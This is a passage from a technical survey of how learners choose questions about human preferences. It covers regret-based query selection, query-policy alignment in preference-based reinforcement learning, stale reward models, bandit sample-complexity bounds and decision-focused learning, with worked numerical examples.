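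ActiveVaR has a milder problem, because the loss it assigns to a state includes losses from later mistakes. Suppose the agent makes two choices in a row. The options are worth 2 and −2 at the first choice and 10 and −10 at the second, but the agent doesn't know which is which and picks at random. With $\gamma=0.9$, its expected loss is $2+0.9\times10=11$ from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its average loss is 10.5. Asking about the first choice lowers this to 9.5, while asking about the second lowers it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong method, and their experiments support this.

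A learner that chooses questions for what they reveal about its total regret can still miss a useful one. Suppose one action returns 0 for certain, and of two others, one returns 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. It takes the safe action, because each of the others returns −25 on average. Its regret is 50 in either case, so asking which risky action returns 50 would reveal nothing about its total regret. The learner would never ask, although the answer would raise its return by 50. PAC-EIG avoids this by comparing the policy's action with each alternative separately.

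### Rewards that are possible but implausible

Worst-case scoring wastes questions when the adversary's reward is feasible but very unlikely. Suppose that in the example with P, Q and S, reward 1 has a probability of 99%. P then has an expected regret of 0.1 and S an expected regret of 3. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities, so a learner that uses it still prefers S and still scores the question about P and Q as removing a regret of 3. For a learner that chooses P, the answer would reduce expected regret by only 0.1. If the person's effort in answering is equivalent to a regret of 0.5, the question isn't worth asking.

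The problem gets worse with many independent rewards. When the learner knows only a range for each, the adversary can set every reward on the other route to its upper limit and every reward on the chosen route to its lower limit. If the routes differ in ten squares and each reward is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance that all ten lie in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. In Regan and Boutilier's experiment with 50 rewards, the learner had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the later ones mainly to prove how good it was.

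Wrong answers also undermine the worst-case guarantee. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes these methods as working under strict uncertainty, in which the learner only sorts rewards into possible and impossible. A single mistake can then permanently rule out the true reward. If people answer 5% of questions wrongly, the chance of all 100 answers being correct is about 0.6%. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) uses expected regret instead, which lets the learner allow for inconsistent answers.

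Wilde and colleagues' posterior weighting also lowers the scores of implausible rewards, but a large enough ratio can outweigh this. A pair of rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.01 and a symmetric regret of 200 would score 1.2, above the 0.99 in the earlier example. Another option is to restrict the adversary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows only rewards within a set distance of the learned one, although it uses the worst case to choose a policy rather than questions.

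The worst case is a better guide when the designer has no reliable prior, or when one bad outcome would outweigh any number of saved questions. For instance, researchers have used minimax regret to choose questions about side effects that a person might find unacceptable. State C in the value-at-risk example is also such a case. Its 3% chance of losing 1,000 justifies a question, but the 95% value at risk is the only regret-based score above that would not reflect this risk.

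## Keeping questions close to what the agent now does

IDRL and maximum regret both plan a new policy for every reward function they sample. When the policy is a large neural network, training one can take hours, so most systems in deep reinforcement learning (the branch that uses such networks) never compute a set of plausibly optimal policies. They train a single policy, which changes gradually. These systems can ask about what that policy currently does instead of asking about the best policies, which takes less computation.

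### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Many of these systems store the agent's past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so the agent needs less new experience. PEBBLE, a 2021 method on which most later ones build, also takes its questions from this buffer. It draws a large batch of random pairs of short clips and shows the person the pairs on which three reward networks, trained from different starting points, disagree most. These answers should improve the reward model, but several researchers noticed that agents trained this way often did little better than agents trained on random questions.

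Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a question can improve the reward model overall but still concern behaviour that the current policy hardly ever produces. They call this query-policy misalignment. For instance, a robot that has learned to stand gains little from a person's judgement between two ways of falling over.

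Hu and colleagues first tested the idea on an agent that had to move across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), with only eight answers to learn from. Random selection and disagreement mostly picked clips from places the current policy didn't visit. The agent learned faster when the questions used its latest clips instead. Its learned reward differed from the true one, which was minus the distance to the goal, but it discouraged detours more strictly. On three walking and running tasks, they also calculated how probable the chosen clips were under the current policy, and found that the probability was low for PEBBLE's clips. Changing only the source of the questions raised this probability and improved the agent's performance considerably.

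The paper's example of a wasted question is less reassuring. A robot is learning to grasp blocks, and a person gives it feedback about not harming people. That feedback doesn't help the robot grasp blocks, but the robot will need it before it works near anyone.

### Recent clips and mixed experience

Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), changes about 20 lines of code in an existing system.

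1. The agent acts and stores its experience in the full replay buffer. A second, small buffer holds only the latest trajectories, ten in most tasks.
2. At regular intervals, the learner picks random pairs of clips from the small buffer and asks the person which clip in each pair is better.
3. It cuts each pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips, gives them all the person's answer, and trains the reward model on them.
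4. It uses the new reward model to recalculate the reward of all stored experience.
5. It updates the policy and the Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Half the experience for this update comes from the small buffer and half from the full one.

The last step matters because an accurate reward for recent behaviour is of little use if the Q-function trains mostly on old behaviour. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over what the current policy does, and $\alpha$ the average error the Q-function adds. Hu and colleagues show that

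$$\text{average error in the estimated value of actions}\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can put the estimates off by 1. The proof strictly requires the distribution of the agent's visits to stay the same from one step to the next. The bound also covers only the current policy's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether another policy would be better.

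The main experiments used six simulated locomotion tasks and three tasks for a robot arm. A program answered the questions by comparing the true rewards of the clips. The table gives the final average over five runs, as a return for locomotion and a success rate for the arm. SURF extends PEBBLE by also training the reward model on unlabelled pairs. The last column gives the results for an agent that received the true reward throughout.

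| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
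| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. At that rate, 100 answers would take a person five to eight minutes, and 10,000 would take eight to fourteen hours. QPA needed far fewer answers than PEBBLE on the easier tasks. On the walking task, it reached 672 with 60 answers, while PEBBLE reached 571 with 150. On the arm tasks, QPA beat PEBBLE by only five to seven points, with standard deviations mostly around 40, so those differences could easily be chance.

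Only part of QPA's gain comes from its questions. QPA also makes 20 pairs of shorter clips from each answer, while SURF makes one and PEBBLE makes none. When Hu and colleagues added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE one at a time, questions about recent behavior helped by themselves, mixed experience added to the benefit, and shorter clips helped in most cases. In a small test, two members of the research team gave 100 answers on the cheetah task, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did.

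Hu and colleagues also tested whether the learner should ask some questions about older behaviour. Agents did worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the full buffer. But the buffer contains only what the agent has already done, so this test doesn't show that questions about untried behaviour are wasteful. QPA relies on the training algorithm to find new behaviour, which it does by rewarding the agent for acting somewhat randomly. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed that reward.

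### Selecting clips by likelihood

A clip's age doesn't reliably show whether the agent would still act that way, because a policy can change sharply in a short time and can also keep old behaviours. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects clips by their likelihood under the current policy. If the policy would take the three actions in a clip with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the clip's likelihood is about 0.65. If the middle probability were 0.1, the likelihood would be about 0.08, and the clip would be a poor guide to the agent's present behaviour.

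Heo and colleagues report that policy-aligned questions alone can give overly local guidance, and their method, PoLiCER, adds a remedy. The model overfits to the early feedback, and the estimated values become too high. The first answers all concern an almost untrained agent, so a reward network that fits them too closely may overrate whatever resembles the clips people preferred then. The Q-function adds up these errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward that is 0.1 too high at every step inflates the estimated return by 10. The agent then does more of what it overvalues, and its next questions come from that behaviour.

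PoLiCER uses the Q-function's outputs to decide when to reset both the Q-function and the reward estimator. A reset discards what a network has learned, so that it can train again without the early answers having already shaped it. In simulated locomotion and arm tasks, PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods. A reset can correct what the network inferred from its answers, but it doesn't add answers about behaviour that no question covered.

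### The route the agent never takes

The four-food example shows a possible drawback of this restriction. The person has rated the apple at 6. The robot still expects the corn to be worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2, so it takes the apple route. If it asks only about foods on that route, the only question left is about the cherry, which is on both routes and so can't affect the choice between them.

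Once the person rates the cherry, the robot knows the reward of everything on its route, and $\epsilon$ in the bound is zero. The corn still has a 31% chance of being worth more than the apple, but the robot will never ask about it. If the person values the corn at 9, the robot loses 3 on every run. IDRL would ask about the corn if one of the candidate policies it samples from the posterior takes the corn route.

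Random actions help only while the agent takes enough of them. If the robot takes the corn route on 5% of its runs, about one in ten random pairs of recent runs will include a run through the corn. If training makes the policy less random and the rate falls to 1%, only about one pair in fifty will. Selecting clips by likelihood makes this worse, because it favors common runs over rare detours.

Questions about the current policy probably work best when the agent can improve in small steps. A walking robot's own clips show which way to improve because a slightly better gait is close to its present one. But the apple route and the corn route have no intermediate steps between them, so the robot would have to try the corn route to produce a clip of it.

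Several later methods keep the focus on the current policy but widen it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models were reliable on familiar behaviour but less so on what the agent did while exploring. Their agent explores rarely visited behaviour near its current policy, and its questions mix familiar and unfamiliar clips. This mixture improved learning, whereas Hu and colleagues' mixture harmed it, probably because Zhu and colleagues' unfamiliar clips show behaviour the policy might soon adopt, while most clips in a full replay buffer show its past behaviour.

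Another approach is to train more than one policy. In *PB2* (2025), one policy is trained on the learned reward, while others also earn a bonus for visiting states that make them easy to tell apart. The questions use recent behaviour from all the policies. In *DAPPER* (2025), the learner trains a new policy each round to differ from the earlier ones, then asks the person to compare it with a stored policy that is easy to distinguish from it. Either method would encourage the robot to try the corn route. These sets of policies resemble IDRL's candidates, but a policy can be distinctive without being plausibly optimal. For example, walking in circles differs from both routes, but a question about it would be wasted.

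*UBP2* (2026) proposes asking about clips with both a high predicted reward and high uncertainty. If the robot adds one standard deviation to each prediction, the corn scores $5+2=7$ against 6 for the apple, so it is worth asking about. The cherry might score even higher, because this rule doesn't check whether both routes share a reward.

### Reward models that go stale

People usually compare responses from an early version of a language model, which then trains against a reward model fitted to those comparisons. As the language model changes, it writes responses unlike those that people compared. Its score from the reward model can then keep rising while its responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

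*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows why more of the same comparisons may not help. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the early model writes between 50 and 150 words. A reward model that can only fit a straight line will learn that longer is better, which is true in that range. The policy then moves to 400 words, where longer is worse. Another million comparisons of answers between 50 and 150 words would produce the same line. The best-fitting reward parameters depend on which responses the policy produces, so parameters fitted to the first policy's responses are generally wrong for later ones, even with unlimited data.

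Testing on the original kind of responses won't reveal this decline. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore reports each reward model's accuracy twice, once on responses from the policy about to be trained and once on responses from a standard dataset. Its reward models differ in the share of their training comparisons that came from that policy, from none to all. But even the reward model trained only on that policy's responses is up to date only when the policy's training starts, because the comparisons come from the initial policy.

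*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compares two policies that started training with the same reward model. The reward model stayed fixed for one policy, while the researchers kept adapting it to the latest responses of the other. Measured by the true reward, the policy with the adapted reward model learned faster and did better on a separate set of prompts.

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about new responses as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system did this for simulated robots and games. Hu and colleagues note that methods which train only on current behaviour avoid misalignment automatically, though they need far more experience. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a way to update the reward model without new human answers. The reward model scores the policy's latest responses, drops the ambiguous ones, sorts the rest into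 good and bad, and trains on the result. But if it gives confidently high scores to 400-word answers, it would sort them into the good group and learn the same mistake again.

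## Bandit problems that show how many questions a decision needs

The guarantees described so far give only upper bounds on how many questions a decision needs, and these can be far too high. Research on bandits, a simpler kind of decision problem, provides lower bounds on how many noisy answers any reliable method needs.

In a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. In many bandit problems, the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible along the way. In best-arm identification, a form of pure exploration, only the final choice counts. The learner tries to find the best arm with an error probability of at most $\delta$, using as few samples as possible. Only the final choice counts, too, when a learner questions a person before it acts, because a question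 about a terrible option burdens the person no more than a question about a good one.

### Why close rivals take so many samples

Suppose a person rates three routes whose true values are 6, 5 and 2, and each rating has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $n$ ratings of one route has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. To tell two routes apart, the learner needs this error to be well below the gap $\Delta$ between their true values, so $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$, and halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed.

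Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found the exact rate. If $\tau$ is the number of samples, any method that meets the error limit on every problem must satisfy

$$\mathbb E[\tau]\ge T^*\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)$$

The second factor is close to $\ln(1/\delta)$ for small $\delta$ and equals 2.65 at $\delta=0.05$. The first, $T^*$, is the characteristic time of the problem. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it lies within a factor of two of a simple sum:

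$$\sum_a\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_a^2}\;\le\;T^*\;\le\;2\sum_a\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_a^2}$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm or, for the best arm itself, the gap to the runner-up. For the three routes, the sum is $2+2+0.125$, so $T^*$ is at most 8.25. The top two routes alone would give 8. The learner therefore needs at least 21 ratings on average, and almost all of them go towards separating the top two. If the second route were worth 5.9 instead of 5, the learner would need at least 2,120 ratings on average.

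The exact value of $T^*$ comes from an optimisation:

$$\frac{1}{T^*}=\max_{w}\;\min_{\mu'\in\mathrm{Alt}(\mu)}\;\sum_a w_a\,d(\mu_a,\mu'_a)$$

The weights $w_a$ are the shares of samples that go to each arm, and $\mathrm{Alt}(\mu)$ contains every set of averages under which a different arm would be best. The divergence $d$ measures how much evidence one sample of arm $a$ gives against such an alternative. The best shares rule out the most confusing alternative as fast as possible. For arms that succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the best shares are about 39%, 42% and 19%, so the runner-up gets slightly more samples than the best arm.

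These shares depend on unknown averages. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop estimates the averages from the samples so far, samples the arms in roughly the shares those estimates imply, and stops when the evidence against every alternative is strong enough. It also samples every arm occasionally, because an unlucky start could otherwise make it permanently stop sampling the best arm. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the number of samples it needs approaches the lower bound.

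A person is more likely to agree to answer 50 questions than to keep answering until the learner is 95% sure. The problem with a fixed number of questions is less well understood, and *Open Problem* (2023) asked what the best achievable error rate is.

### Measuring one thing to choose another

In the three-route example, a rating of one route gives no information about the others. Linear bandits cover cases where it does, such as routes that share foods. Each arm is a vector of features $x$, and its average reward is $x\cdot\theta$ for an unknown parameter vector $\theta$. In an ordinary bandit, a learner stops sampling an arm once it is clearly not the best, but Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) point out in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* that in a linear bandit such an arm may still be the most useful one to sample, because its reward can help show which of the two leading arms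 is better.

The stopping rule is similar to one based on the decision regions described earlier. For each arm, the parameters under which it is best form a cone, and together the cones fill the parameter space. The learner keeps a confidence set of parameters consistent with its samples, and stops when this set fits inside one cone.

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that samples from a set of measurements $\mathcal X$ but must find the best member of another set $\mathcal Z$. In one of the paper's examples, a bartender pours a customer several affordable whiskies to decide which expensive one to recommend. This is the bandit problem mentioned earlier, which includes Lindner and colleagues' task as a special case if every answer is a noisy weighted sum of rewards.

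| Transductive linear bandit | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Unknown parameter $\theta$ | The reward of each state |
| Measurement $x$ | A question, as the weights it puts on the states |
| Option $z$ | A policy, as its expected visits to the states |
| Value $z\cdot\theta$ | The policy's return |
| Gap $(z^*-z)\cdot\theta$ | The regret from choosing policy $z$ |

Let $\lambda_x$ be the share of questions that go to measurement $x$, and let $A(\lambda)=\sum_x\lambda_x\,xx^\top$. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, Fiez and colleagues show that the learner needs at least $\psi^*\ln(1/2.4\delta)$ answers on average, where

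$$\psi^*=\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z\ne z^*}\;\frac{\|z^*-z\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}}{\big((z^*-z)\cdot\theta\big)^2}$$

The norm in the numerator is defined by $\|v\|^2_{A^{-1}}=v^\top A^{-1}v$. After $N$ answers in the proportions $\lambda$, the variance of the learner's estimate of the gap is the numerator divided by $N$. The fraction is therefore the number of answers at which the standard error of the gap equals the gap. The maximum is over rivals and gives the number for the one that is hardest to rule out. The minimum is over mixes of questions and makes that number as small as possible. For independent arms with unit noise, $\psi^*$ is half of $T^*$, so this bound is somewhat looser than Garivier and Kaufmann's.

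Other designs choose measurements without considering the decision. A G-optimal design minimises the largest error over all the measurements, so it estimates them all about equally well. A D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about $\theta$, which for Gaussian beliefs means maximising the information gain about the reward parameters. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that both designs divide their samples among the measurements in the same proportions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that D-optimal designs are particularly popular for collecting the preferences that train language models. These designs are closely related to the usual baseline for robots, which also maximises information gain.

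### The most useful question can be about a worthless option

Suppose a robot has three routes. One collects an apple and has features $(1,0)$, and another collects a pear and has features $(0,1)$. The third is a mixed route that collects 0.995 apples and 0.0998 pears on average, so its features are $(\cos 0.1,\sin 0.1)$. The person values the apple at 1 and the pear at 0, so $\theta=(1,0)$. The robot doesn't know $\theta$, but it can ask for a noisy rating of any route.

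The apple route is best, with a value of 1, and the mixed route has a value of 0.995. The two differ by about $(0.005,-0.1)$, almost entirely in the number of pears. The mixed route would be better if a pear were worth more than about 0.05, so the robot mainly has to find out whether a pear is worth that much. Rating the pear route is the most useful, even though that route is worthless.

The table compares three ways to divide the ratings. The last column is the fraction in the formula for $\psi^*$, with the mixed route as the rival.

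| Design | Apple route | Pear route | Mixed route | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the decision | 5% | 95% | 0% | 440 |
| Every direction equally well | 50% | 50% | 0% | 801 |
| Only the two best routes | 50% | 0% | 50% | 160,000 |

An ordinary bandit method would soon drop the pear route and compare the other two directly, which takes over 300 times as many ratings as the best design. Estimating every direction equally well takes only 1.8 times as many as the best design, but this difference is small because there are only two foods. If there were ten, and each of the eight new ones had its own route worth nothing, the fraction would rise to about 4,000 for the design that treats all directions equally, compared with about 450 for the design aimed at the decision.

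With $\delta=0.05$, even the best design needs at least about 930 ratings here, and a robot that skipped them and took the mixed route would lose only 0.005.

### Eliminating options in rounds

The best design depends on $\theta$ and on which route is best, so a learner can't compute it in advance. Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, RAGE, gets close to it by eliminating options in rounds. In round $t$, the learner does the following.

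1. It finds the proportions $\lambda$ that minimise the largest value of $\|z-z'\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}$ over all pairs of remaining options.
2. It takes enough samples in these proportions to estimate every difference in value to within $2^{-(t+2)}$, with high probability.
3. It estimates $\theta$ by least squares from this round's samples.
4. It removes every option whose estimated value is more than $2^{-(t+2)}$ below that of another.

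The tolerance is one eighth in the first round and halves each round after that. The learner stops when one option remains. It can still sample an option after ruling it out as a choice. In the example, the learner rules out the pear route after the first round, and from then on gives that route about 95% of its samples.

With high probability, the number of samples is at most

$$c\,\psi^*\,\ln\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal Z|^2\ln^2(1/\Delta_{\min})}{\delta}\;+\;r\log_2\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

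where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, $c$ is a constant, and $r$ is the minimum number of samples needed to round the proportions to whole numbers. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound. By contrast, Fiez and colleagues prove that a design fixed in advance can need more samples by a factor of $d$, the number of features.

Constant factors matter when a person has to answer the questions. In the three-route example with $\delta=0.05$, RAGE's formula gives about 23,000 samples for the first six rounds, after which the learner can usually drop the mixed route. If it needs a seventh round, the total is about 86,000. RAGE also discards the answers from earlier rounds when it makes a new estimate. Fiez and colleagues leave reusing those answers to later work. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm whose number of samples matches the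 lower bound.

Standard confidence intervals don't apply to a learner that chooses every sample in light of the last one, because they assume that the answers don't influence which samples come next. The interval that Soare and colleagues use for such a learner is wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. They tested this learner on a version of the example above with an angle of 0.01 and up to ten dimensions, and it did no better than designs fixed in advance. Their own method, which adapts only between rounds, needed about as many samples as an ideal learner that knew $\theta$. Its sample count barely changed as dimensions were added, while the fixed designs needed more and more samples.

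Fiez and colleagues repeated this test, and RAGE again did about as well as the ideal learner. In other tests, earlier adaptive methods did poorly. One samples every arm at least once, so it needed more samples as the number of arms grew, even when most of them were near-duplicates. Another chooses samples to estimate the arms instead of the differences between them, and it needed far more samples than RAGE on arms spread randomly over a sphere.

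In the transductive test, the learner could measure only single features. Half of the options were single features, and each was paired with a nearly identical option at an angle of 0.1, as in the example with the apple and the pear. Only one pair contained the best option, and RAGE clearly beat a fixed design that had to account for every pair. RAGE never chose the wrong option in any of these simulations, although $\delta$ allowed it to be wrong 5% of the time, which suggests that it took more measurements than necessary.

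### Answers in the form of preferences

*Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) extends the transductive setting to comparisons. The measurement is the difference between two options, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer. *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (Ochoa Rivera and Tewari, 2024) adds a lower bound and the first version of Track-and-Stop for such problems.

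Comparisons are less informative than ratings with unit noise. If the person picks one option with probability $p$ and $\beta=1$, an answer carries $p(1-p)$ times as much information about the difference in reward as a rating does, and $p(1-p)$ is at most a quarter. If the robot in the example could only ask whether the person prefers each fruit to nothing, it would need about four times as many answers.

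The answers give even less information when the person has a strong preference, because answers that never vary don't show how strong it is. If the apple route and its rival are the only two policies left, the direction of the preference is enough to choose between them. Its strength matters when the learner has to combine answers to different questions, such as how many pears would make up for a lost apple.

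*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) recovers some of the missing information by timing the answers. People decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the psychological model the paper uses, the average choice, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, divided by the average decision time is proportional to the difference in value. If a shopper always skips two products but skips one twice as fast, the learner infers that the shopper dislikes that product about twice as much.

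The researchers fitted this model to each participant in three existing datasets and then simulated a search for the participant's favourite option within a fixed amount of time. Using response times consistently reduced the number of wrong choices. A design that favoured close comparisons did worse than one that treated all comparisons alike. Close comparisons give more information per answer, but they take people longer, and the learner doesn't know in advance which comparisons will be close. But the simulated answers came from the same model that the method assumes, so the results don't show how well the method works with distracted people. The paper warns that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing.

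Other work drops the assumption that each option has a value that depends on its features. It assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in more than half of their comparisons. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that comparing options other than the winner can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the winner beats option X only 51% of the time, but option Y beats X 90% of the time. No option beats a Condorcet winner more than half the time, so the learner can rule out X by comparing it with Y. Y's win rate against X is 0.4 above one half, while the winner's is only 0.01 above, so ruling out X with Y takes roughly 1,600 times fewer comparisons. The learner first has to find Y, and the paper's bound includes the comparisons needed for that search.

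Comparisons can also differ in cost. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) looks for the best of several language models while minimising the total cost of the comparisons instead of their number. The same approach would suit a robot that asks people to compare two pictures in some questions and two long videos in others, since the videos take longer to judge.

Agnihotri and Jain (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, apply pure exploration to whole policies. Their method starts with old comparisons from a rater who may be unreliable, then collects new ones. Both the reward and how the environment works are unknown, whereas the mapping in the table assumes each policy's visits are known. They prove a bound on the expected regret of the final policy, which they describe as the first of its kind for learning from preferences. Their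 method also beat earlier ones in simulations and on image generation.

Pure exploration works poorly if the agent's behaviour matters while it is still asking questions. When *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested a pure-exploration version of its algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart, the agent performed badly during training, as the researchers expected. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also count losses during training. They ask about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy, and they prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

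### What the bandit models leave out

Best-arm identification treats every wrong choice as equally bad, so most samples go to the closest rivals, where a mistake matters least. Lindner and colleagues made the same objection to maximising information about which policy is best. A simple remedy is to accept any option within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the goal in *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026). With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the robot in the three-route example would only need to rule out the pear route, which takes about a hundredth as many ratings.

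The number of policies is more of a problem for computation than for questioning. RAGE's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from three options to the $10^{70}$ policies of Lindner and colleagues' small grid would multiply the samples in the first round by about 60 if the rest of the formula stayed the same. But no program can compare every pair of $10^{70}$ policies, and Lindner and colleagues call RAGE's design step infeasible in their setting. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for an earlier comparison-based method, whose search for the most confusing alternative is combinatorial in the number of items. A learner can shorten the list to a few candidates, but then $\delta$ doesn't cover the chance that the best policy was left out.

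The linear formulas also apply only when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Giving every state its own weight always meets this condition, but then $d$ is the number of states. A neural network that learns its own features doesn't meet it, so none of these bounds apply directly to the reward models used for language models.

The least realistic assumption is that the noise in each of a person's answers is independent. The designs repeat the same few questions hundreds of times, and someone who has rated the pear route once will probably remember the rating and repeat it, so the errors won't average out. Asking many people avoids the repetition, but they may value pears differently. A consistent bias is worse. If the person always rates the pear route 0.1 too high, the robot will conclude that a pear is worth more than 0.05 and choose the mixed route, and further ratings will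 only make it more confident.

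## What decision-focused learning shows about errors that matter

In the bandit example, an error of 0.1 in the value of a pear is enough to change the robot's route. In the four-food example, no error in the cherry's value, however large, changes the robot's decision. Decision-focused learning is a branch of machine learning that trains models to avoid errors that change decisions, even if they make more errors that don't.

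Decision-focused learning deals with predict-then-optimize problems, in which a model predicts unknown quantities and an optimiser then picks the best option according to those predictions. A navigation program, for example, predicts travel times from the weather and the time of day, then computes the fastest route. The usual practice is to train the model for accuracy and ignore the optimiser.

Suppose two routes actually take 10 and 12 minutes. If a model predicts 20 and 25, its squared error is $10^2+13^2=269$, but the driver still takes the faster route. If it predicts 11.5 and 11, its squared error is only 3.25, but the driver takes the slower route and loses 2 minutes.

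The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) describes which prediction errors are harmless when the task is to pack the most valuable items into a limited space. Overestimating the value of an item that belongs in the best selection never changes the selection, and neither does underestimating the value of an item that doesn't belong. If there is room for one item and the true values are 2.5 and 3, predicting 30 for the second does no harm, but predicting 3.1 for the first leads to the wrong choice and loses 0.5 in value.

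### A loss that measures the decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined a loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that counts only the harm to the decision. Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, and $w^*(c)$ the cheapest decision under costs $c$. The SPO loss, named after the paper's title, is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c)$$

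This is regret, measured in costs instead of rewards. When several decisions tie for best under the predicted costs, the loss uses the one with the highest true cost. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by predicting zero for every cost.

The SPO loss is hard to train with because it is flat almost everywhere. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model in small steps that lower the loss. At predictions of 11.5 and 11, moving either number by 0.1 leaves the driver on the slower route, so the loss stays at 2 and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The loss changes only where the two predictions tie, and there it drops to 0. With more routes, the possible predictions divide into cones like those in a linear bandit, and the loss is constant inside each cone.

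Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which is never smaller than the SPO loss and does have a slope. They derive it in three steps.

1. All decisions that are cheapest under $\hat c$ have the same predicted cost. Subtracting $\alpha$ times that cost and adding it back therefore leaves the SPO loss unchanged, for any number $\alpha$. The loss is then the largest value of $(c-\alpha\hat c)\cdot w$ among those decisions, plus $\alpha\,\hat c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c)$. Taking the maximum over the set $S$ of all possible decisions can only raise it.
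2. Set $\alpha=2$.
3. Replace $\hat c\cdot w^*(\hat c)$, the lowest predicted cost, with $\hat c\cdot w^*(c)$, the predicted cost of the truly best decision. This can't be lower.

The result is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\{(c-2\hat c)\cdot w\}+2\,\hat c\cdot w^*(c)-c\cdot w^*(c)$$

This function is convex in $\hat c$, so gradient descent on the predictions can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. In the example, the first route has a true lead of 2 minutes, so if the model predicts a lead of $g$, the formula reduces to $\max(0,\,2-2g)$.

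| Predicted times | Predicted lead of the first route | Squared error | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 25 | 5 | 269 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 11.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 11.5 and 11 | −0.5 | 3.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 and 11 | −2 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The SPO+ loss is zero once the predicted lead is at least half the true one. When the predictions are 11.5 and 11 minutes, its slope shows that the first should fall and the second should rise. Changing each by 0.2 minutes per step gives 11.3 and 11.2, then 11.1 and 11.4, which already gives the right route. The loss reaches zero two steps later. Each step requires one run of the optimiser, with costs of $2\hat c-c$.

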